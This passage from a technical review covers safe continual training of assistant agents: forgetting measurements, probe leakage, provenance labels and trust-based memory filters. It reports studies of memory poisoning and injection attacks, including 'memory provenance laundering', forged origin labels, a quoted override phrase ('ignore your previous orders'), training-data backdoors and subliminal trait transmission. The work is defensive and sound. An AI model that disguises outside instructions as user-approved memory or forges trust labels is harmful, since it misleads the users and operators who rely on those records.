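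In one run, the model trained on its own correct solutions and its average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but it lost the ability to solve 106 of the 1,163 test problems. Noise alone typically made an unchanged model appear to lose 8. The researchers had chosen problems near the limit of the model's ability, so ordinary work would probably show a lower rate of loss.

Small safety tests are prone to false alarms. With 10 prompts that a model should refuse, one changed answer moves the score by 10 percentage points. One such test showed a 10-point drop in refusals after self-training, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repeat measurements gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so Xu and colleagues conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. An operator who cannot accept a 5-point fall could not rule one out from this result.

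They also recommend at least three training runs with different random seeds before judging a method. One method lost 0.55 problems for every problem gained in its first run, but 1.53 and 1.33 in the next two. The extra runs matter when an operator is choosing the method that will produce every night's adapter. To decide whether to release a single adapter, the operator needs only repeated measurements of that adapter.

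Studies of other kinds of models need a baseline too. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), a study of image classifiers, corrects three of its own earlier results because the original analysis had not measured the value each statistic would have if there were no effect.

### How probes leak into training

A probe also misleads if the model has trained on its answer. This can easily happen with session logs, because one episode can produce many training examples. Suppose the assistant completes an order on a supplier's site, and the pipeline splits the episode into steps labeled "search", "choose a size" and "pay". If the operator holds out steps at random for testing, the model trains on most of the order and is tested on the rest. It can pass by remembering that order, even if it couldn't place another.

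The operator should split the data by episode, so that everything from one episode is in either the training set or the test set. Yang and colleagues follow this rule even when parts of an episode belong to different skills. For ALFWorld, they group identical action sequences across skills, keep reserved groups reserved in later rounds, and exclude any sequence already in the replay data. For question answering, they remove duplicate questions across the sets before attaching answers.

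Facts need a slightly different rule. If only one episode mentions a supplier's returns policy, holding that episode out of training means the model never learns the policy. So the operator has to train on the fact and reserve some questions about it for testing. Those questions show whether the model can answer in new words, but they aren't evidence of a broader skill.

Running the test can leak the probes into the training data. If an operator puts the probes through the live assistant, the questions and answers enter the session log, and the next night's pipeline may train on them. The operator can prevent this by marking test sessions so that the pipeline skips them. A user may also happen to ask a reserved question, which the operator can catch by comparing each night's training questions with the list of probes.

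ENGRAM's comparison may contain a leak in the other direction. Reserving a record keeps it out of training but does not necessarily remove it from the store the base model searches. The base model could then look up the answer to a probe, and the new weights would have to match an inflated score. As a result, the agent would keep records it no longer needs.

### Declaring what an update may change

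Probes cover only the things that somebody thought to test. Usama and Qadir instead compare the old and new models on ordinary traffic. Before training, the developer describes the inputs that the update may affect, for example "questions about this supplier's returns", and publishes a hash, a short code computed from the description. Any later edit to the description would change the code, so the developer cannot redraw the limits to fit the result. With $E$ for the declared region and $d_0(x)$ and $d_1(x)$ for the old and new models' decisions on an input $x$, the leakage of the update is

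$$\lambda = P\big(d_0(x) \ne d_1(x) \mid x \notin E\big)$$

The measurement needs only the two models' decisions, so it works without correct answers. Usama and Qadir tested it mainly on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven fields. A LoRA update on medical questions changed 9.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions outside medicine, while regrouping the old model's requests, with no update, changed 0.7%. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, which hid the fact that 7.7% of those decisions had switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across their medical, legal and rule-changing LoRA updates, only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region.

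One update was meant to make the model file science and technology news under business. It did so for most of the articles, but it also changed 21.8% of decisions on other subjects. In the training data, business was always option C, and the model had partly learned to prefer that letter. Shuffling the options reduced these unintended changes to 7.9%.

If an update changes nothing outside its region, a small sample can give good evidence that its leakage, the share of outside inputs it changes, is below 2%. If the true leakage were 2%, the chance of seeing no change in $n$ inputs would be $0.98^n$, which falls below 5% at 149 inputs. Operators prefer to watch results arrive and stop when they look good, which requires a stricter test. In a simulation, recalculating an ordinary confidence bound after every five inputs wrongly approved 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the 2% limit.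 Usama and Qadir's sequential test wrongly approved 3.3%, and it needs 172 inputs to approve an update with no leakage.

To pass such a test, most updates needed an extra training term that penalises departures from the old model's decisions on unlabelled prompts in the deployment's format. This term reduced leakage three- to sevenfold for LoRA updates on medicine, law and the shuffled news rule, though on one of two models it also removed part of a small medical gain. With the term, Usama and Qadir could certify a limit of 5% using a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. The method does not yet work for open-ended chat, where regrouping requests to the unchanged model was enough to alter the substance of 11 to 21% of replies.

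Leakage can add up from night to night, just as small rises in loss can. If each of 30 updates changes decisions outside its declared region on 1% of all traffic, together they could change decisions on up to 30%. Leakage is also an average, so an operator still needs probes for the subjects that matter most.

### Why a retained lesson can be false

A retention check does not show that a new lesson is true. Like held-out text from the session log, probes that an operator writes from the log treat its errors as correct. A model that repeats the false "90 days" gets a higher consolidation rate, and one that still repeats it a month later gets a higher retention score. Declared limits don't catch the error either, because the wrong answer lies inside the region the update was meant to change. Yang and colleagues state that their release test does not establish factual reliability or safety.

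Replay can make the error last. Before each update, Zhang and colleagues have the current model answer the earlier questions again, then train the next version to match those answers. If the current model's answer includes the incorrect 90-day period, the next version is trained on that error again.

When the operator corrects the returns policy from 90 days to 30, a model that learns the correction fails the old probe and appears to have forgotten a lesson. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only lessons that are still valid, but in a live system someone has to decide which lessons those are. For the returns policy, that means checking the claim against the supplier's terms and finding out how "90 days" got into the log.

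## Keeping track of where a lesson came from

To find out how "90 days" got into the log, an operator needs a record that the system made when the text arrived. Reconstructing the history later is hard, because the assistant's reply, the session summary and the training examples may all contain the number without mentioning the web page. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents can document their evidence, says the record for a stored memory should include the memory's source, time, writer, supporting evidence, confidence and the policy that applied. If a newer memory replaces it, the record should also keep the previous version and the reason for the change.

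### What a provenance record contains

A system that trains on its own sessions also has to record whether each attempt worked. The table shows a record for the assistant's reply about the returns policy, with invented details.

| Field | Entry for the reply | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The assistant | Separate the user's words from the model's |
| Channel | Chat reply after a web search | Exclude a whole source, such as email |
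| Session | Session 412 | Find everything else from that session |
| Time | 3 March, 14:10 | Replace an old policy with a newer one |
| Outcome | Unknown | Keep failed work out of training |
| User's reaction | Accepted | Find attempts that the user rejected |
| Model | The version that wrote the reply | Find text from a model that turned out to be faulty |
| Parents | The user's question and the web page | Trace the claim back to the page |

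The channel does not always show who wrote the text. If the shop worker pastes a supplier's email into a message, a system that infers the author from the channel would label the email as the user's own words.

The outcome and the user's reaction need separate fields, because a user can sincerely thank an agent that failed, as Kongsilp's airline customer did. Something other than the model should also determine the outcome. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system that turns an agent's past runs into short written lessons. It labels each run a success or a failure using the benchmark's result, never the model's own report.

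Code can then assign text a trust level based on its author and channel. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses six levels, from lowest to highest: unknown, external text, trusted tools, the user's history, the user's explicit confirmation, and the system itself. Text with no recorded source gets the lowest level, so a gap in the record cannot make it look more trustworthy.

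### How labels pass to summaries and training examples

Most training examples are derived from other text. If a text $d$ has parents $p_1,\dots,p_k$, its origins $O$ and its trust $T$ are

$$O(d) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{k} O(p_i), \qquad T(d) = \min_{i} T(p_i)$$

A derived text therefore keeps every origin of the texts it came from, and it is trusted only as much as the least trusted of them. Suppose the shop worker writes that the shop's jackets come from a supplier called Harlow, and the assistant then finds the page with the wrong returns policy.

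| Text | Origins | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| User: "We buy our jackets from Harlow." | User's message | User |
| Web page: "Harlow accepts returns for 90 days." | Web page | External |
| Summary: "The shop's jackets come from Harlow, which accepts returns for 90 days." | User's message, web page | External |
| Training example: "How long do we have to return a jacket?" "90 days." | User's message, web page | External |

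The training example's only direct parent is the summary, but the example inherits both of the summary's origins. If the pipeline writes 20 exchanges from the summary, all 20 get the same label. The model that writes them is recorded in the model field but adds no trust, because trust is the minimum across parents and a trusted parent cannot raise it. The order of merging doesn't change the label either.

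Repeatedly producing the same lesson should not raise trust in it. The IBM system counts how many times the agent's runs produced each lesson. One lesson with a high count was to keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first full page for the last one and failed a task that it had passed without the lesson. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the lesson's wording by hand. They would not run such a system unattended without some signal of whether a lesson is correct or out of date.

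Xu and colleagues apply the minimum to each claim instead of the whole summary. The claim that the jackets come from Harlow keeps the user's level of trust, while the 90-day claim remains external. Trust can rise only if the platform records an event such as the user's confirmation, and the increase applies only to the same user, target and kind of action. Their code matches claims to sources by exact identifiers, such as accounts and file names. A returns period mentioned in ordinary prose has no such identifier, so this method would be harder to apply to training data.

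### Why the model should not write its own labels

If a summarising model writes the source label for its own summary, the label is ordinary text that the web page being summarised could influence. For example, a page containing the words "confirmed by the user" might lead the model to give its summary that label.

Xu and colleagues tested a method that infers a memory's source from its wording. On replayed agent runs, the strict version blocked every legitimate action, and the permissive version let 98.4% of attacks through. They also had models mention sources in their summaries, with no separate check before the agent acted. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote these summaries, attacks succeeded in 97% of scripted cases, compared with 87% for ordinary summaries.

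OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, stores its memories as text and merges them in a scheduled background pass that its developers call dreaming. (OpenClaw-RL, the training framework described earlier, is a separate research project.) OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* defines four classes of origin: the owner, the agent working from the owner's material, untrusted outside content, and system instructions. Code labels each memory with its class and stores the label in database columns that the model cannot change through what it writes.

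Dreaming removes every untrusted or system candidate before it builds a prompt for the merging model. The assistant can still search for untrusted text, but no matter how often it recalls that text, the text cannot enter the curated file that the assistant normally loads at the start of a session.

When the model merges entries, it returns the new text with a list of the entries it used. Code then labels the new entry with all of their origins. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026) states the principle as "the model never carries provenance", but the code still depends on the model's list. If the model leaves out an entry it used, the new entry could lose its link to that source. In OpenClaw, this would mainly make later deletion less complete, because untrusted candidates never reach the merging model. In a system that merges trusted and untrusted text, the same omission could leave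 the result without an untrusted label. Counting everything in the prompt as a source would prevent that, but it would mark more text as untrusted.

An operator can also exclude whole sessions by source, such as every session that came through the Gmail connection. The check uses recorded facts about the session and runs before the pipeline reads the transcript.

### How much of OpenClaw's design has shipped

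On 25 August 2026, the developers accepted the plan for session origins, exclusions and deletion. OpenClaw's release notes, *v2026.8.1* (2026), list all three. The plan leaves one feature for later, an option to refuse a deletion when someone has a legal duty to keep the data.

OpenClaw has also changed how it treats web content. In July 2026, an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* stated that when the assistant restated a web page, its text got the label of whoever had sent the message. If the owner asked about returns, the reply with the false 90 days was not marked untrusted. The newer design marks everything the assistant writes after a web result as untrusted until the next user message.

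The documented rule can still mislabel a source. If the shop worker replies, "Thanks, write that up for the staff," the assistant writes its note in a new turn. The note would then count as the agent's work from the owner's material, although its 90-day figure came from the page. Tools also have to declare that their output came from the network, and reading a local file does not count, so a web page could lose its label when the assistant opens a saved copy.

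OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* lists further gaps. An excluded session can still edit memory files directly if its tools allow it, and the exclusions do not apply to raw transcript indexing. Some entries that predate the tracking have no recorded origins. OpenClaw does not claim that its gates stop every poisoning attack.

### When a summary hides its source

Xu and colleagues use the term "memory provenance laundering" for a rewrite that makes outside text look like the user's own. In their example, a web page tells the agent to resume "workflow PM-A011" whenever it sets up a monitor, and the summary records this as the user's workflow. In a later task, the agent may treat the entry as permission to act. This rewrite hides who made the claim, whereas Kwon's memory products removed the doubt from a claim.

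Six open models wrote memories for scripted cases and for cases based on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use banking, travel and office tools. In the AgentDojo attack cases, 96 to 100% of memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. Most did not lead directly to harm. When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, 99% hid their source, but only 8% led to an unauthorised action. An operator who counted only successful attacks would have missed most of the mislabelled memories, and a nightly pipeline could still train on them.

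The table compares defences when Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories. Each of the two sets had 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions. The adaptive attacks used tactics such as splitting the instruction across several texts or presenting it as a preference.

| Defence | Scripted attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
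| None | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Filter for risky content | 20% | 50% | 93% | 100% |
| Block memories that name an action or its target | 73% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| Require a confirmation phrase in risky memories | 40% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Combination of text rules | 73% | 50% | 3% | 100% |
| Permission check without source records | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
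| Permission check with source records | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The text filters either missed most attacks or worked on only one of the two sets. A filter that looks for signs of an outside source had no effect on ordinary summaries, and attacks still succeeded in 87% of scripted cases with Qwen2.5-3B and in all of them with Llama 3 8B. When the system had already kept the source with each memory, filtering stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate actions.

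The zeros are partly due to the test's design. The permission check allows a risky action only if the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and every legitimate case had such a record while no attack did. The test shows how well the check works when labels are accurate, but it doesn't measure how accurate they would be in a live system. When the researchers deleted the source from 20% of records, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions went through. When they forged 10% of confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

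The study concerns text memory, where a system can check a memory's label each time the agent is about to act. An answer from trained weights doesn't come with a list of the examples behind it, so for consolidation the system has to check sources before training.

### How labels disappear without an attacker

Fides, a planner that labels data by trustworthiness and tracks those labels through an agent's tool calls, erases them by design at the end of each run. *MemLineage* (2026) instead attaches the label to the stored memory, so the agent can still identify an outside source in a later session.

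Jayaram and colleagues' pipeline groups similar lessons and has a model merge them into guidelines. Because of a bug, an early version rebuilt each guideline's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of supporting lessons and a tag that another team relied on. A second bug counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice in the same merge.

The pipeline now requires the guidelines' lesson counts to add up to the number of original lessons, and a regression test checks this. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. Since 144 of those came from one lesson each, the other 47 had to account for the remaining 146 lessons. If the model leaves a lesson out of its merges, the code carries that lesson over unchanged.

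The total can be correct even when the origins are wrong. If the merge credits a lesson about one supplier to another supplier's guideline, the counts still add up to 290. A stronger test for training data would compare each merged record's origins with all the origins of the records merged into it, and stop the update if they differ.

### What the least-trusted rule costs

A language model's reply can depend on anything in its prompt, so a strict version of the rule treats everything earlier in the session as a parent of the reply. Suppose each turn has a 10% chance of bringing in a web page. The $n$th reply then has no web page among its parents with probability $0.9^n$, so only about 9 replies in a 50-turn session would count as trusted. If the label cleared at every user message, as in OpenClaw, about 45 would. About 36 replies would therefore be trusted under the second rule but not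 the first. Some of them would repeat a page's claims and others would be unrelated to those claims, but neither rule separates the two groups.

OpenClaw has a similar drawback in how it handles its two main memory files. Each file has a single trust record, so one tracked write from an untrusted turn marks the whole file as untrusted. The assistant then stops loading the file automatically, and later writes do not clear the mark. Even the owner can cause this by editing the file in an ordinary text editor. The file then no longer matches its stored fingerprint, so the assistant's next tracked write marks it as untrusted.

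The strict rule could exclude nearly everything an agent learns from working with tools. A shopping agent chooses products by reading product pages, which are outside text, so even a correct purchase would count as derived from an untrusted source. Labeling single claims instead of whole sessions would exclude less, if a system could reliably match each claim to its source.

Repeated claims can still be wrong, as the faulty page-limit lesson shows, so an operator who instead admitted outside claims once several sessions had repeated them could still let in errors. That policy would also discard useful lessons that appeared only once. Jayaram and colleagues measured the value of such lessons on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, by adding guidelines to DeepSeek-V3.2's prompt. Adding all 191 guidelines raised task completion by 9.5 percentage points, while adding only the 47 with at least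 two supporting lessons raised it by 5.9. The difference is about six of 168 tasks, only slightly more than the five or so that the researchers treat as noise.

### Which records to train on

These labels are the inputs to an admission rule. OpenClaw, the IBM system, and Xu and colleagues' permission check all work on text memory, but an operator could adapt their rules to weight updates as follows. The pipeline checks the rows from top to bottom and stops at the first match.

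| Decision | Records |
|---|---|
| Drop | Sessions from excluded sources, text that the assistant merely recalled from its stored memory, and reserved test questions |
| Hold for review | Records with missing labels, claims that contradict an earlier record, and attempts where the outcome and the user's reaction disagree |
| Store as text only | Outside claims that nobody has confirmed, attempts with an unknown outcome, and failures labelled as failures |
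| Train on | Complete records with only trusted origins and, for attempts, a verified success |

Lessons from failed attempts stay available as text because they can be useful warnings. In the IBM run, they made up 62 of the 290 lessons. A text record keeps the label "failure" next to the lesson, which an ordinary training example would not.

Under this rule, the user's statement that the jackets come from Harlow goes into training. The 90-day summary stays as text with a link to the page, so the assistant can check the source again before answering. The 90-day claim could enter training only after someone compared it with Harlow's terms and the platform recorded the check. That person would probably discover the 30-day limit.

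The rule would still admit the shop worker's own mistake if the worker typed "90 days" from memory, because the record would be complete and its source trusted. The operator can reduce this risk by varying trust by subject, since users know their own preferences but may be wrong about a supplier's terms. The required level of trust can also depend on who will use the model. Xu and colleagues require more trust for a purchase than for a search, and an operator could require more for a shared model than for one user's adapter, because one customer's statement is outside text for every other customer of a shared model.

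## What filtering by provenance has been shown to achieve

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether filtering training records by provenance protects a model's weights. A direct test would train one adapter on a full session log and another on only the records that pass a provenance filter, then compare what each model gets wrong and what it fails to learn. The measured results for provenance filters come from agents that store memories as text and never change their weights.

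Some work on training comes close to filtering by provenance. *Optimus* (2025) describes a defence against toxic conversations in a chatbot's training data, including data from recent users, but it treats the whole dataset as untrusted and does not sort it by source. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) trains a model to read origin labels so that it ignores instructions hidden in data, but does not use the labels to choose the training data. Its researchers had to build their own labelled examples because standard training sets do not record which passage came from which source. In their study of hostile queries, Feng and colleagues found that replacing the text used for the updates removed most of the added harm, so the choice of training text matters, but they did not use origin labels to make that choice.

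| What the filter reads | Results for text memory | Results for training data |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | One filter cut injection attacks from 75% to 0; another hid true answers | No known test |
| Content | False facts fell from 50% of new memories to between 1% and 37% | A model's preferences passed through filtered text |
| Outcome | Fewer unfulfilled plans entered memory as facts | A shopping agent stayed stable for a year; a customer-service agent still declined |

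### An origin check on injected memories

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, describe Curator, a system that decides which text memories an agent keeps, shares with other agents and accepts from them. It scores each memory $m$ as

$$\rho(m) = \frac{V(m) - \lambda H(m)}{b(m)}$$

where $V$ is the memory's expected usefulness, $H$ its expected harm, $b$ its size in bytes, and $\lambda$ the weight on harm. Part of $H$ is a provenance risk, which depends on where the memory came from (an outside source, another agent or the agent itself), how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an instruction. The researchers fixed the weights on these features in advance, so an attacker cannot shift them by feeding the system examples.

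In the experiments, attackers wrote memory entries that looked useful for the questions they wanted to influence. Without Curator, four such entries made the attack succeed 75% of the time. With Curator, no attack using two to fifteen entries succeeded on any of three small open models. Wu and colleagues call this result structural because an injected entry can enter memory only through the admission check, which scored all of them below the threshold. Adding more entries of the same kind therefore cannot help the attacker, but the result holds only for entries that score below the threshold. On a physical test system with two robot arms and a hub, attacks succeeded 2 to 3% of the time with the provenance check and 62 to 64% without it.

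Attackers regained some success by forging the origin of their entries to look like the agent's own. With fifteen such entries, their success rate reached 30%. It probably stayed below 75% because the check also measures how much an entry resembles an instruction.

Removing the provenance risk from the score raised attack success back to 75% and barely changed task accuracy (0.604 instead of 0.605). This removed all three features at once, so the comparison does not show how much origin contributes. A genuine lesson from another agent also comes from outside, and it passes because it neither reads like an instruction nor reinforces itself. The same is true of "Harlow accepts returns for 90 days", so Curator might well accept it.

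### Why a trust score can fail in both directions

Other systems let untrusted text into memory and rank it lower when they search. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested this in Aegis, a memory layer from Karunanidhi's company. The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, and added three false memories for each question. For example, one listed 15 Spotify playlists for a user who had 20. These 360 memories made up 1.2% of the collection and cut accuracy from 85% to 30%.

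Leaving out terms that do not affect the argument, Aegis gives each memory the score

$$S = w_s\, s + w_t\, \tau$$

where $s$ is the memory's similarity to the question and $\tau$ is a trust value, 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. An untrusted memory with similarity $s_u$ outranks a trusted one with similarity $s_t$ when

$$s_u - s_t > \frac{0.7\, w_t}{w_s}$$

The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its numbers fit the version here. Aegis shipped with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which set the limit at 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and beat the genuine evidence by 0.32, so the trust term made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the limit to 0.544.

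Suppose the shop worker asks how long Harlow accepts returns, and the memory holds three relevant records with these invented similarities.

| Record | Similarity | Score with shipped weights | Score with raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker's remark that a jacket came back (trusted) | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| The false page, worded like the question (untrusted) | 0.82 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
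| Harlow's real terms (untrusted) | 0.95 | 0.570 | 0.428 |

The false page outranks the worker's remark with the shipped weights. Raising the weight moves the remark above both pages, although the remark does not answer the question. Even a perfect match from an untrusted source would score only 0.45. Aegis passes the 15 highest-scoring memories to the model, so 15 loosely related remarks from the worker would be enough to keep Harlow's terms from reaching it.

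Karunanidhi's further tests confirmed this.

| Contents of the memory | Accuracy with no trust weight | With the shipped weight | With the raised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted answers and untrusted false memories | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, with some harmless chat also marked untrusted | 31.7% | – | 70.0% |
| Untrusted answers and no false memories | 85.8% | – | 4.2% |

The 70% overstates how well the filter performs, because the harmless untrusted chat never contained an answer and hiding it removed distractions. When the answers themselves came through an untrusted channel, the raised weight hid all of them. The model then mostly said that it did not know, which is safer than repeating a falsehood. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a system with a tenth of its answers in untrusted records would lose about a tenth of its answerable questions.

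A weight between these two is unlikely to solve the problem. An attacker can raise a record's similarity score by about as much as the scores of genuine records differ, so a weight that reliably stops the attacker will also rank genuine records too low. Karunanidhi therefore proposes a cap on the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources. Untrusted text cannot exceed the cap however closely it matches the query, but there is still some room for untrusted records when they contain the only answer.

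Nobody has built or tested this cap in Aegis, and it would have to be tight. In the undefended attack, the three false memories for each question took three of the 15 places, so a cap of three would have excluded none of them. A cap also would not separate the false page from Harlow's real terms within the places it allows. A percentage cap on training data could be weaker still, since 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor in models trained on very different amounts of clean text.

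### Storing who made the claim

A memory can also keep an outside claim without treating it as a fact. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, compared several memory designs on invented chats and emails. One design, a graph, stores a statement in a received email as a claim by the email's sender. Spencer asked 14 questions, three times each, that were meant to make the assistant assert something planted in an email. With the graph, the assistant did this in none of the 42 trials. Two designs that rewrote the emails as flat notes each failed on two of the 14 questions.

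The assistant also passed every trial when it read the full transcript, which still showed who wrote each message. The protection therefore seems to come from keeping the source visible, whether in a graph or in plain text. With only fourteen questions tested, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%.

In a separate test with six emails, the flat notes led the assistant to assert three false claims, which came from a subscription notice, an invoice and a message impersonating a known contact. It did not assert the absurd claim of a lottery win. Marking a note "unconfirmed" did not reliably stop the assistant from asserting the claim.

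Veracium, a software library that Spencer released with the study, has a stricter rule. If a claim's only support comes from third parties, the assistant can report it as unverified but can't assert it as fact. For example, the assistant could tell the shop worker that a web page lists 90 days, but not that Harlow accepts returns for 90 days. The main comparison did not test this rule.

Distrusting third parties can make a model fail questions even when nobody is attacking. While preparing the test, Spencer gave a model the complete set of messages and asked it 220 questions. It failed five of them because it would not state facts that appeared only in someone else's email, such as a message from a relative. An assistant that manages a mailbox would often need such facts.

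An operator could write training examples in the same style that name the source in the answer, such as "One web page gives 90 days for Harlow." No study here tested whether a model would keep that attribution after training. Slocum and colleagues found that false documents had about the same effect whatever source they cited, so the model might learn the number but not that it is uncertain.

### Filters that read the content

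Filters designed to detect attacks can miss ordinary falsehoods. Aegis also screens each memory's text before storing it, and this screen caught 83% of the hidden instructions in a standard test but blocked none of Karunanidhi's 360 false memories. An instruction such as "ignore your previous orders" has a recognisable form, but a false memory such as "You have 15 playlists" differs from a true one only in its number.

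Such screens can also block harmless text. Two common detectors flagged 43% of harmless sentences that contained words typical of attacks, while the full Aegis screen flagged 3.5%. One of those detectors might stop a shop assistant from remembering a warning about a scam.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, check whether a new fact has support. Before storing a fact $m$ taken from a context $c$, the system asks a model five times how strongly $c$ supports $m$, from 0 to 1. It stores the fact only if the average

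$$\hat p(m \mid c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k$$

is at least 0.7. The researchers tested this on equal numbers of true and false facts. One set was synthetic. The other two used real conversations, to which they added statements with a single detail changed, such as Germany for Sweden. The counts below follow from their published percentages for Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | False facts admitted | True facts rejected | False share of admitted facts |
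|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | about 12 of 1,000 | almost none | 1.2% |
| Long conversations between friends (LoCoMo) | 15 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Chats about the speakers' own lives (MSC) | 22 of 41 | 3 of 41 | 36.7% |

The gate made different errors on the two sets of real conversations, though the results in the last column look similar. On LoCoMo, it rejected many true facts because they were only implied or were spread over many messages. On MSC, it kept nearly all the true facts but also admitted more than half of the false ones. Using Llama 3.3 70B as the checker cut the false share on LoCoMo to 19.0%, but the gate still rejected 32% of the true facts.

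The synthetic result is a best case. The texts were short and clear, some false facts openly contradicted themselves, and the model that wrote the test also did the checking. The gate also had an advantage in the real-conversation tests, because the researchers had already stored the correct version of each fact for comparison. It would have no stored version to check against when it received, for example, a first claim about a new supplier.

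Half the facts in these tests were false, which would be unusual in a working log. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 candidate facts are false and the gate makes errors at the same rates as on LoCoMo. It would admit 3 false facts and about 574 true ones, reducing the share of false facts from 1% to 0.5% but rejecting about 416 true facts. That loss might be acceptable for a shared model with plenty of data, but not for an assistant that needs to remember one shop's suppliers.

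A source can also fully support a false claim. If the assistant extracts "90 days" from a page that gives 90 days, the page supports the claim even if the figure is wrong. ConsistencyGate can catch an assistant that misreads its source, but it can catch an error in the source only if another record contradicts it.

A memory system can record a possibility as a fact, for example by listing Seattle as a user's home after the user mentions perhaps moving there. *AgentMemGate* (Sharma, Fowlersmith and Maamari, 2026) uses a model to classify each extracted statement as a speculation, a completed event, a correction or something else. It holds speculations outside the memory, with written conditions for accepting or deleting each one, and checks later messages against those conditions.

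The test of the gate used 147 written conversations containing 88 plans that were abandoned or remained open. With an extractor that records values literally, the gate reduced the share of these plans stored as current facts from 23.9% to 3.4% (from 21 plans to 3). With a more cautious extractor, which tries to record plans as plans, the gate reduced the share from 10.2% to 5.7% (from 9 plans to 5), and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

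Part of the low rate comes from plans that the system lost. The gate held 55% of all plans with the literal extractor and 33% with the cautious one. Many of the remaining plans matched no field in the user's profile, so the system neither stored nor tracked them. The gate also depends on clear confirmation. In a separate test where users only hinted that a change had happened, for example by mentioning an activity that implied it, the gated literal system answered 13 of 20 questions correctly. The ungated one answered 19 correctly because it had stored each plan as a fact from the start.

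Delay would also suit nightly training. An operator could keep a plan as text and leave it out of the weights until the user confirms it, even if that takes several nights.

### What origin cannot settle

If a trusted user mentions a possible move to Seattle and the model stores Seattle as their home address, the record is wrong even though its author, session and date are correct. Checking a record's origin also can't catch honest mistakes, such as a shop worker misremembering a returns policy, or establish whether an attempt succeeded.

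An untrusted origin is also weak evidence of falsehood. In Karunanidhi's test with harmless untrusted chat, about 94% of the untrusted records were not part of the attack, so a filter that removed them all would have been wrong about most of them. Such a filter might also change the balance of the data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for poisoned multimodal training data, cautions that filtering can remove legitimate examples at different rates from different sources. For example, a shop assistant trained only on trusted records might learn a lot about the staff's preferences but very little about suppliers.

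A timestamp isn't enough to identify outdated facts, because it shows which of two records is newer but not whether the newer one replaces the older one. In one of Spencer's tests, a memory system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health and later replaced it with a passing cold. Both statements came from the user and were true when the system stored them. In Kwon's experiments, the memory products made the opposite error and kept Alice's old access rights.

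Provenance labels can be wrong or forged. Karunanidhi's results assume that an attacker cannot change a memory's trust level, but the paper cites Yedidel Louck's argument that this is hard to guarantee. According to Louck, an attacker can make outside text look trusted by having the agent summarise it, having a trusted tool repeat it, or making several sources appear to agree. The system therefore has to record the text's origin when it arrives. Xu and colleagues similarly found that filtering after summarisation comes too late for many attacks.

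*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a design that does this in code and sends the owner's approvals through a separate channel that the model cannot write to. The researchers prove that the gate is sound if the software meets certain conditions, but they do not measure a working system.

Marking a reliable source as untrusted can do as much damage as forging a label. If someone connects Harlow's official price list through a channel marked untrusted, Aegis with the raised trust weight would almost never retrieve it. If the operator also trains only on trusted records, the model would not learn the prices either.

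### Why it matters which model wrote the data

A text can also carry something that no reader would find in its content. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

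*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and have it write 10,000 sequences of numbers. They keep only the outputs made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and train a student model on them without the instruction about cats. They then ask the student about its preferences. If it names cats more often than it did before training, the trait has passed through the numbers. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning.

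The effect also occurs in ordinary language, which is closer to a session log than number sequences are. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal, using a strict filter to check that each one kept the original meaning. Training on them raised the student model's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 when their content contradicted it. The researchers conclude that filtering content is probably not enough, and suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model directly.

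*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight new tasks, using LoRA adapters and the same base model for teacher and student. In summarisation, the task closest to consolidation, a preference for whales passed to the student nearly 100% of the time, but a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. An operator who tested for one trait could therefore miss another. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that early in training a student can also pick up traits similar to its teacher's, and that the effects become more distinct later.

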